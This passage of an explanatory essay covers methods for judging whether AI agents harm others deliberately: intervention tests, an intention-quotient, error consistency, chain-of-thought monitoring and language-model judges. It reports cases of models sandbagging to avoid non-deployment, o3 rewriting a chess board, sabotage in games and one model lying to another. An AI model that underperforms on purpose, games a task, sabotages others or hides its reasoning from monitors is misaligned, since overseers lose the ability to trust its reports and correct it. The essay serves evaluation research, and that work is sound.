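| It wants the co-player to lose apples | 9% | 9% | 60% |
| It wants the apples for itself | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| It freezes when anything is near | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| It freezes when it predicts a collision | 9% | 60% | 60% |

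Each row has a different pattern, so the three experiments together can separate explanations that no single experiment can. The predictions are idealised, though. A hostile D might mistake the cart for a co-player and block it, and a greedy D might not notice that the apples come back.

An evaluator can use the same approach when a language-model agent cancels a team's meeting to get a room, by rerunning the task with another suitable room free. If the agent still cancels the meeting, the evaluator should check whether it saw the free room before suspecting that it meant to cause harm.

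### When the change itself alters the agent

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead. This is consistent with GPT-4 intending to make the user say "banana".

In another case, the definition gave an implausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user claimed to have that knowledge. More plausibly, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about, or shifted the balance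 between being helpful and avoiding harm.

The orchard wall could mislead in the same way. If D never saw a wall there in training, seeing one might disrupt its behaviour. A good control is an identical wall with a gap wide enough for the co-player. If D goes back to blocking 60% of the time, the sight of a wall didn't cause it to stop.

The result also depends on who knows about the change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the mathematics of interventions to games where agents know about some changes but not others when they choose their behaviour. Even a hostile D will keep blocking if it can't see the wall. If the co-player knows about the wall, it may stop approaching, and then D's drop to 9% won't be evidence about its aim. The evaluator can avoid the second problem by replaying approaches recorded before the wall went up.

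A hostile agent might also ignore the wall out of habit. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a similar test on animals. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the food starts to arrive whether or not it presses. The animal presses less if it was pressing to get the food rather than out of habit. If D's training rewarded it for the co-player's losses, it may have learned to step into the corridor whenever anyone approaches, and it may still do so when the wall is there. It would then stay at 60%, like an agent that freezes when anything is near.

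An evaluator who has the training code could continue D's training with the wall in place, and train a second copy for equally long without it. If D stops blocking only when trained with the wall, the co-player's losses had probably kept the behaviour going. Such tests do not dependably identify habits, at least in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López et al., 2025) reports that a version in which responding prevents the reward did not detect them.

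### Scope of agency and the intention-quotient

After an accident, investigators often start with a single record of what happened. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to judge the agent from such a record, or "trace", by comparing it with the best and worst agents that could have been in its place. At each step they calculate three probabilities that the harmful event will happen. P_max is the highest that any policy could achieve from that situation, P_min is the lowest, and P_agent is the probability under the agent's own policy. Then:

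scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention-quotient = (P_agent − P_min) ÷ (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices matter. The intention-quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it does as much as possible to prevent it.

A trace's scope is the average scope of its steps. Its quotient is the average of the steps' quotients, weighted by scope. Suppose one step has a scope of 0.8 and a quotient of 0.9, and another has a scope of 0.1 and a quotient of 0.1. The trace's quotient is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.81. This is close to the first step's quotient because the agent could hardly affect anything at the second step.

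In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues reached a verdict only when the average scope was at least 0.5. They treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. They classed all other results as "not enough evidence".

In the test case, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing where a parked truck blocks the view and the road is slippery. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and the comparison excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. The original trace had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18. The car behaved much like one trying to hit the pedestrian, but even the best policy would have made a collision only a little less likely than the worst.

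The method then generates variations on the accident, changing where the road is slippery and how slippery it is, how cautious the pedestrian is, and whether the truck is there. It adds them five at a time until it can reach a verdict or hits a limit.

| Traces, including the original | Scope of agency | Intention-quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
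| 16 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

With 21 traces, the averages passed both thresholds, which counted as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared this car with two others in the same scenario. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), describes how they designed the cars.

| Driver | Design | Traces | Scope | Quotient | Verdict |
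|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Intentional |
| 2 | Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Non-intentional |

The second driver got its verdict because it falls between the driver that hunts pedestrians and the one that avoids them, not because the method lacked evidence. The second driver had plenty of scope, and the method had used all 100 traces it was allowed. The quotient had settled at about 0.53, so another hundred traces would probably have left it there. The thesis therefore treats a middling quotient as a possible sign of recklessness or negligence.

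The thesis also proves that an agent's quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus its quotient for causing it. The cautious driver therefore scores 0.86 for avoiding a collision, the same as the first driver scores for causing one. Cano Córdoba suggests setting the thresholds according to the standard of proof, so that a criminal case would need stronger evidence than a civil one. He also lists reasons why an agent that intends an event may score below the maximum: its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a slightly different environment.

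Another addition is a definition of commitment. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the event is still possible but not yet nearly certain. An agent still counts as committed if it turns to something else once the event is nearly certain, as D does when it leaves the walled-off corridor.

### Recklessness and foreseen harm

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind that an evaluator could easily lump together as "not intentional". *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes oblique intent, which covers the side effects of what somebody directly intends, and argues that algorithms are more likely to commit crimes through such side effects than through direct intent. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would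 start the fire whether or not the car burned, so under their definition he doesn't intend to destroy it. Courts often treat such side effects as seriously as intended ones.

Recklessness and negligence involve less certainty that harm will result. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) defines an agent as reckless if it knows about a risk but doesn't take adequate precautions, and as negligent if it doesn't know about the risk but perhaps should have. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless.

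The wall can't separate these cases, because a D that earns a reward for standing in the corridor stays there with or without the wall, whether or not it can predict what happens to the co-player. An evaluator could look for signs of that prediction in other situations. If D steers round the co-player when a collision would delay D, but not when only the co-player would suffer, ignorance is unlikely to explain its behaviour. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) proposes formal definitions of oblique intent that don't require knowing the agent's rewards, which would suit agents like D.

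Foreseen harm may matter as much as intended harm when deciding whether to let an agent into the orchard. They are still different findings and need different remedies, since moving the reward out of the corridor would stop this D from causing harm but would not stop a hostile one.

### Where the quotient fails and the wall helps

The second driver scored well below the first, but a reckless agent can score higher than a hostile one. Suppose the harmful event in the orchard is the co-player giving up on a trip. The most obstructive policy causes this on 90% of trips and the most considerate on 10%. A greedy picker that works at the mouth of the corridor and ignores everybody causes it on 74% of trips. Its quotient is (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.80, above the threshold for intentional behaviour. A hostile agent that always reaches the corridor too late might cause it on only 25% of trips. Its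 quotient is 0.19, which under this method is evidence that it meant no harm.

The wall test can correct both errors. When a wall shuts the co-player out, the greedy picker keeps working in the same place, while the inept obstructer stops rushing to the corridor. The evaluator can detect the obstructer's change if they count its attempts to reach the corridor as well as the time it spends there. The quotient can't be calculated in this test, because with the co-player shut out, P_max and P_min are both 1, the scope is zero, and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. An evaluator using the quotient therefore has to discard situations in which an agent can't affect the outcome, even though these can be the most informative about its aim.

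Some faults can give even a competent agent a high quotient for something it did not intend. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 and so speeds only in slow zones. Its quotient for speeding would be high, and he defends this result by arguing that, for other road users, the car is "functionally equivalent" to a deliberate speeder. That is reasonable when deciding whether to allow the car on the road. But an engineer who has to repair it needs to know whether it is misreading the limit or speeding deliberately, and could find out by sending it the limit by radio, since the faulty car would then slow down.

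A further problem is that every variation Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate has to end in the harmful event. They keep the recorded movements of the car and pedestrian and change the surroundings, so they assess the agent only in situations that lead to a collision. The cautious driver still scored 0.14, so this doesn't make every agent look guilty, but it leaves out the occasions when an agent avoided trouble early. The equivalent in the orchard would be to study only the trips on which the co-player gave up and ignore those on which D stepped aside. The wall test avoids this problem because the evaluator counts every approach, however it ends.

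The published averages also suggest that the later variations differed from the earlier ones. Scope depends on the situation, not the agent, so batches drawn in the same way should have had about the same average scope. The table implies averages of about 0.36 for the first five variations and about 0.57 for the next fifteen. The method allows evaluators to favour traces with more scope, which may explain the difference. If so, an evaluator should state that the verdict applies to the situations in which the driver had most control.

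The calculation also treats everyone except the agent as part of the environment. Cano Córdoba and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to the agent as long as the model predicts the others accurately, and they leave shared intentions for later work. But the scores depend heavily on who the others are. If a co-player gives up whenever it sees anybody, even the most considerate agent might cause it to give up on 80% of trips. The scope could then be at most 0.2, which is too low for a verdict on any agent. Two agents that block the corridor one behind the other would each have a scope of zero. A wall helps in this case, because a hostile agent can reveal itself by leaving even if its blocking made no difference.

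Accurate models are hard to get outside small simulations. The car's world has about 120,000 states, and the software needs the probability of every transition between them, as well as the agent's choice in each state. Somebody would first have to translate a neural network agent into that form. The wall test needs only an environment that the evaluator can change, although it relies on the agent understanding the change as the evaluator expects.

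It doesn't by itself fix the problem with the stopping rule. The quotient method checks after every five variations and stops once it has a verdict, so a few unusual traces early on can decide the result. Suppose an agent's quotient would average 0.70 over a very large number of traces, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and scope isn't a problem. After 100 traces, its average would exceed 0.75 less than 0.05% of the time, but after only five, it would do so about 23% of the time. An evaluator who reran the wall test until D's behaviour changed would make the same mistake.

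The remedy is to fix the number of episodes beforehand and randomise when the wall goes up. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) sets out such a design for AI agents in general. The evaluator specifies in advance which moments are eligible for an intervention, then decides at random whether to intervene at each one. The analysis needs only the record of what happened, the random assignments and the final outcomes, not access to the agent's workings. In the orchard, the evaluator would toss a coin each time the co-player sets off for the corridor and raise the wall on heads. But an intervention can affect later opportunities to intervene. A wall early in the episode may send D to the far trees, where it will be badly placed to block the next approach whatever its aim. The simplest solution is to compare only the first approach in each episode.

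## Judging repeated runs, written reasoning and transcripts

An evaluator can also learn about D without changing the orchard, by saving the game as the co-player sets off for the corridor and restarting it from there many times. If C blocks the corridor in 3 of 10 reruns and D blocks it in 9, C's blocking looks like an occasional slip, while D's looks like something it does reliably.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

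Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by doing things that further no goal at all. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

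error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means the model errs the same way every time, and a score of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

To apply this in the orchard, the evaluator has to decide what the right answer is, such as leaving the corridor clear. If an agent blocks the corridor with probability p, one of the formulas Hägele and colleagues use gives a bias² of 2p² and a variance of 2p(1 − p). These add up to an error of 2p, so error-incoherence is 1 − p, which is 0.7 for C and 0.1 for D.

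For a single saved state, the measure is the share of reruns in which the agent didn't block. It becomes more useful when the evaluator takes several states and divides their total variance by their total error. Suppose two agents each block in 30% of all reruns from ten saved states. One blocks 30% of the time in every state, so its error-incoherence is 0.7. The other always blocks in three of the states and never in the other seven, so its error-incoherence is 0. The evaluator should then look at what those three states have in common.

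Ten reruns are too few for firm conclusions. C's true blocking rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%, and D's from 56% to nearly 100%, so the ranges overlap. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question. With 9 blocks in 30 for C and 27 in 30 for D, the ranges would be 15% to 49% and 73% to 98%, which don't overlap.

Something also has to vary between reruns. If the agent always takes its most probable action and the simulator reuses the same seed, every rerun will be identical, so even an erratic agent will look consistent. Hägele and colleagues varied the model's random choices and, on some tasks, the worked examples before each question.

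The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about topics such as self-preservation. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer, since long attempts at the same question also had less consistent errors than short ones, although they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

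Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they didn't study harm to co-players, so their results don't show whether that harm follows the same pattern. They believe the training objectives suited the tasks they chose, and worry that consistent errors would dominate where the objective was wrong. An agent rewarded for its co-player's losses would be an extreme example of a wrong objective.

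An agent can also be consistent without being hostile. One with a navigation fault may get stuck at the corridor entrance in all 10 reruns, which gives it an error-incoherence of 0, lower than D's. The two copies of a language model that kept picking the same ball were perfectly consistent once the randomness in their output was turned off, though neither was trying to hurt the other. A hostile agent can be inconsistent if it is inept or obstructs only occasionally.

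The evaluator can learn more by checking what stays the same across reruns. A stuck agent makes the same movements each time. An agent trying to keep the co-player from the apples might stand in the corridor in some reruns and strip the tree before the co-player reaches it in others. Its movements would vary a lot while the co-player's loss hardly changed. A fault would not explain that pattern well, although a greedy agent that eats whatever it can reach might also produce it.

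### Mistakes that cost only others

We would expect three blocks in ten from a clumsy agent, but also from one that feigns clumsiness. Researchers call deliberate underperformance by a model "sandbagging". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a model with the goal of advancing mathematics learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In another experiment, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics. Summerfield and colleagues note that this may only show that models follow instructions.

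Mistakes that harm only other agents are one warning sign of feigned clumsiness. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. A single bad call could be a mistake, so they recommend checking for a pattern. Which side the mistakes favour also matters. Suppose the player makes 20 wrong calls and 18 of them favour the player. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either side, 18 or more out of 20 would favour the player about once in 5,000 times.

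In the orchard, the evaluator would list C's pointless stops and note who lost apples each time. If C were just clumsy, it should often lose apples too. If it stopped only when it had nothing to gain by moving, that would be a reason to suspect the stops were deliberate.

But ordinary training can produce the same pattern. An agent rewarded only for its own apples gets better at avoiding mistakes that lose it apples. Its training doesn't correct mistakes that hurt only the co-player, so most of its remaining mistakes may be of that kind. The evaluator should therefore compare C with harmless agents that had the same kind of reward.

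The evaluator can also give the agent more to lose from its mistakes, for example by putting a very valuable apple beyond the corridor. If C suddenly walks straight to the apple, it was able to avoid stopping all along. This would be a good reason to doubt that C is clumsy, but it wouldn't prove that C had been pretending, since an agent may not bother to move well when little is at stake. If C keeps stopping, it is either clumsy or willing to give up the apple to seem clumsy.

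### What written reasoning adds

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that this will miss some misbehaviour and may not remain possible.

Written reasoning can help distinguish between causes that produce the same moves. If a language-model version of D steps into the corridor after writing that keeping the way blocked will make the co-player give up, a navigation fault is unlikely. If it writes that it is waiting for the co-player to go first, the two agents probably have different conventions. The text can also reveal a misunderstanding, as when o3's thoughts in the company simulation suggested that it expected to lose any information it sent.

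However, the written reasoning may be a rationalisation rather than a description of what led to the action. Summerfield and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers added a hint about the right answer to multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 20% to 30% of the time, so somebody who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the real cause. Similarly, an agent might step into the corridor because its training rewarded this, while writing that it was looking for apples.

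An agent's written reasoning can also sound more hostile than the agent is in other settings. Summerfield and colleagues compare language models to actors, who can improvise as gangsters without wanting to hurt anybody. This comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model will behave the same way outside the test. It matters less for judging what happened during the test, because an agent that blocks the corridor while playing a villain still chooses its actions to cause the co-player's loss.

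An explicit plan to obstruct, followed by the obstruction it describes, is therefore fairly strong evidence of deliberate harm in that episode. Innocent-sounding reasoning is much weaker evidence of innocence. The evaluator can test a stated reason by changing the situation so that the reason no longer applies. For example, if D writes that it is standing in the corridor until an apple regrows, the evaluator can provide a ripe apple and see whether D leaves.

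Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons to expect this to continue. Better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write.

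### Language models as judges

A test may produce thousands of transcripts, so evaluators often have a language model read them. Fig, the game-generating system from Gu and colleagues, gives its judge detailed rules for separately labeling whether sabotage was attempted, executed and successful. An attempt counts even if the game rejects the move, but ordinary competent play doesn't count as sabotage. Neither a change in score nor a player's own statement is enough to establish sabotage. The judge has to cite numbered events from the record and can answer that there isn't enough evidence.

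Another rule forbids the judge from assuming that a player knew something that only the full record contains. This would matter in the orchard if D stepped backwards into the corridor while the co-player was behind D and out of sight. The record would show the co-player's position, so a careless judge could easily assume that D knew it too.

Fig also uses code to check what happened in the game. If the code finds the behaviour, its verdict overrides the judge's; otherwise, the judge's verdict stands. This rule is risky for sabotage, because code can confirm that a player destroyed a resource but often not that the player meant to hurt anybody.

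To check the judge, one person labelled attempts in 59 cases from 37 games. A second person independently labelled a random 20 of those cases and agreed with the first on 17. After the researchers removed two faulty cases, a judge with general rules agreed with the first person on 49 of 57. A judge with rules written for each game agreed on only 44, mainly because it more often failed to give an answer.

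These results are encouraging, but agreement in 17 of 20 cases is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 62% to 97%. The cases covered six behaviours, including cooperation, so they don't show how reliable the judge is on sabotage alone. On the vaguer question of whether scripted opponents behaved realistically, two human reviewers agreed in only 14 of 29 episodes.

For 10 of the sabotage games, Gu and colleagues also ran a matched control, a version without the changes meant to encourage sabotage. Attempts were 16.0 percentage points more common in the altered games, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 32.0. A control like this partly protects against a judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share f of the innocent episodes and misses a share m of the real attempts, and that both shares are the same in the two versions. Then:

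measured rise = true rise × (1 − f − m)

The general judge was wrong in 7 of the 56 cases it answered, or 12.5%. If f and m were both 12.5%, a true rise of about 21 points would appear as 16. The judge's mistakes would hide part of the rise but couldn't create one. This no longer holds if its mistakes differ between the two versions, for example because a briefing full of talk about rivals leads it to label ordinary moves as sabotage.

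The controls also differed from the altered games in more than one way. In an auction game designed to elicit exploitation, the altered version changed a rule, told the player about the change and used a scripted opponent, while the control kept the original rule and used a language model as the opponent. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these differences.

In a sabotage game about a relief fund, the altered version added a briefing about fiduciary duty, which made withholding aid from the beneficiary an option. Attempts rose from 3 in 15 episodes to 12 in 15. A model might have withheld aid because it thought the briefing required it. The loss to the beneficiary would still be deliberate, but an evaluator should be cautious about concluding that the model tends to sabotage others when it has no such duty.

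A judge can also miss a misunderstanding like the one in Fig's berth game, "Lantern Berths", where a model misread a number and concluded that an ally had betrayed it. An evaluator could catch such errors by pausing a copy of the game at that point and asking the model what the number means. If the model answers wrongly, the evaluator should tell the judge before the judge labels anything that follows.

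### Why people see intention

Evaluators usually check a machine judge against human labels, but people have biases of their own. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a new programme to raise profits, knowing that it will also harm the environment but not caring either way. Of those who read this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In another version the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. Only 23% said he helped it intentionally. The Many Labs 2 project repeated the experiment in 2018 with thousands of participants and found the same asymmetry.

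Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake or part of what "intentionally" means in everyday speech. Either way, it is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know what an agent's behaviour is organised to produce. Suppose a greedy picker works at the mouth of the corridor and ignores everybody. Reviewers may call this deliberate if the co-player gets fewer apples as a result, but they probably won't call it deliberate help if the same behaviour keeps the co-player away from a patch long enough for the apples to regrow.

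Summerfield and colleagues warn that people also tend to attribute beliefs and desires to animals and computers that superficially act like humans. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", many people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

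If an evaluator designs a scenario in which an AI agent can succeed only by hurting a co-player, and instructs it to succeed at all costs, the agent's choice may reflect the scenario more than any general tendency. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether the same behaviour occurs with a harmless cover story. For example, a model that wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting itself down might waver just as much when choosing between two desserts, in which case its wavering about shutdown would be less alarming.

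Summerfield and colleagues also criticise a study of models playing chess against a strong computer opponent. One model, o3, tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which they accept as hacking. But the study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Such a move could just be a bad one. They argue that researchers should not treat every departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of bad intent, because models also make mistakes through random variation.

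These criticisms have limits. One clear case refutes the claim that a model never sabotages others, even without a control group. Controls matter much more for finding out how often it does so and why. Deception is also hard to describe without mentioning beliefs, since deceiving somebody involves trying to make them believe something false. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such language is sometimes reasonable, but want researchers to establish first that the model represents the truth accurately while giving false information.

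In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) acknowledge many of these problems with experiments and study real use instead. They analysed more than 183,000 transcripts posted on the social network X and found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, each scoring at least 5 out of 9 on their rubric.

Using transcripts that people have posted avoids contrived scenarios, but people are more likely to post a transcript if it alarms them, so the number of posts doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Many posts also include the user's own interpretation. One post says that Opus lied to Gemini because Gemini was refusing to transcribe a video. A judge who reads that caption first will find it hard to consider that Opus may have made a mistake.

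### Labelling transcripts blind

The simplest safeguard is to hide information that could sway the judge. The evaluator removes the agents' names, mixes transcripts from different agents and conditions, and hides each judge's labels from the others. Fig's human reviewers couldn't see the automated verdicts, but they knew which behaviour they were looking for. It would be safer to let judges choose between clumsiness, competition, misunderstanding and sabotage.

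Because harm can influence judgements of intention, some judges should also see transcripts that stop before the co-player's loss becomes clear. If the agents are language models, one group of judges could see only their actions and another could also see their written reasoning. If the verdict depends mostly on the written reasoning, the evaluator should report that.

The evaluator should also include control transcripts from agents whose aims they already know. Suppose judges label 40 transcripts from each of five sources without knowing where they came from:

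| Source of the transcripts | "Sabotage" | "Not sabotage" | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless clumsy agents | 6 | 26 | 8 |
| Skilled agents that never learned to give way | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Known saboteurs | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 25 | 8 |
| D | 22 | 8 | 10 |

C's labels are almost the same as those of the harmless clumsy agents. Without these controls, C's 7 "sabotage" labels could have looked like strong evidence against it. D's labels are closest to those of the known saboteurs, but the judges also often gave the "sabotage" label to skilled agents that had never learned to give way. Saboteurs received that label four times as often as clumsy agents, but only 1.4 times as often as these skilled agents. The transcripts are therefore much stronger evidence that D isn't clumsy than that it is hostile.

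A "cannot tell" label keeps judges from guessing, but the evaluator has to count these answers openly. Dropping D's 10 unclear transcripts gives a sabotage rate of 22 out of 30, or 73%. Counting them all as innocent gives 55%, and counting them all as sabotage gives 80%. Gu and colleagues calculated such bounds for their missing labels. Their average attempt rate across all six behaviours was 45.2%, with bounds of 40.6% and 53.8%.
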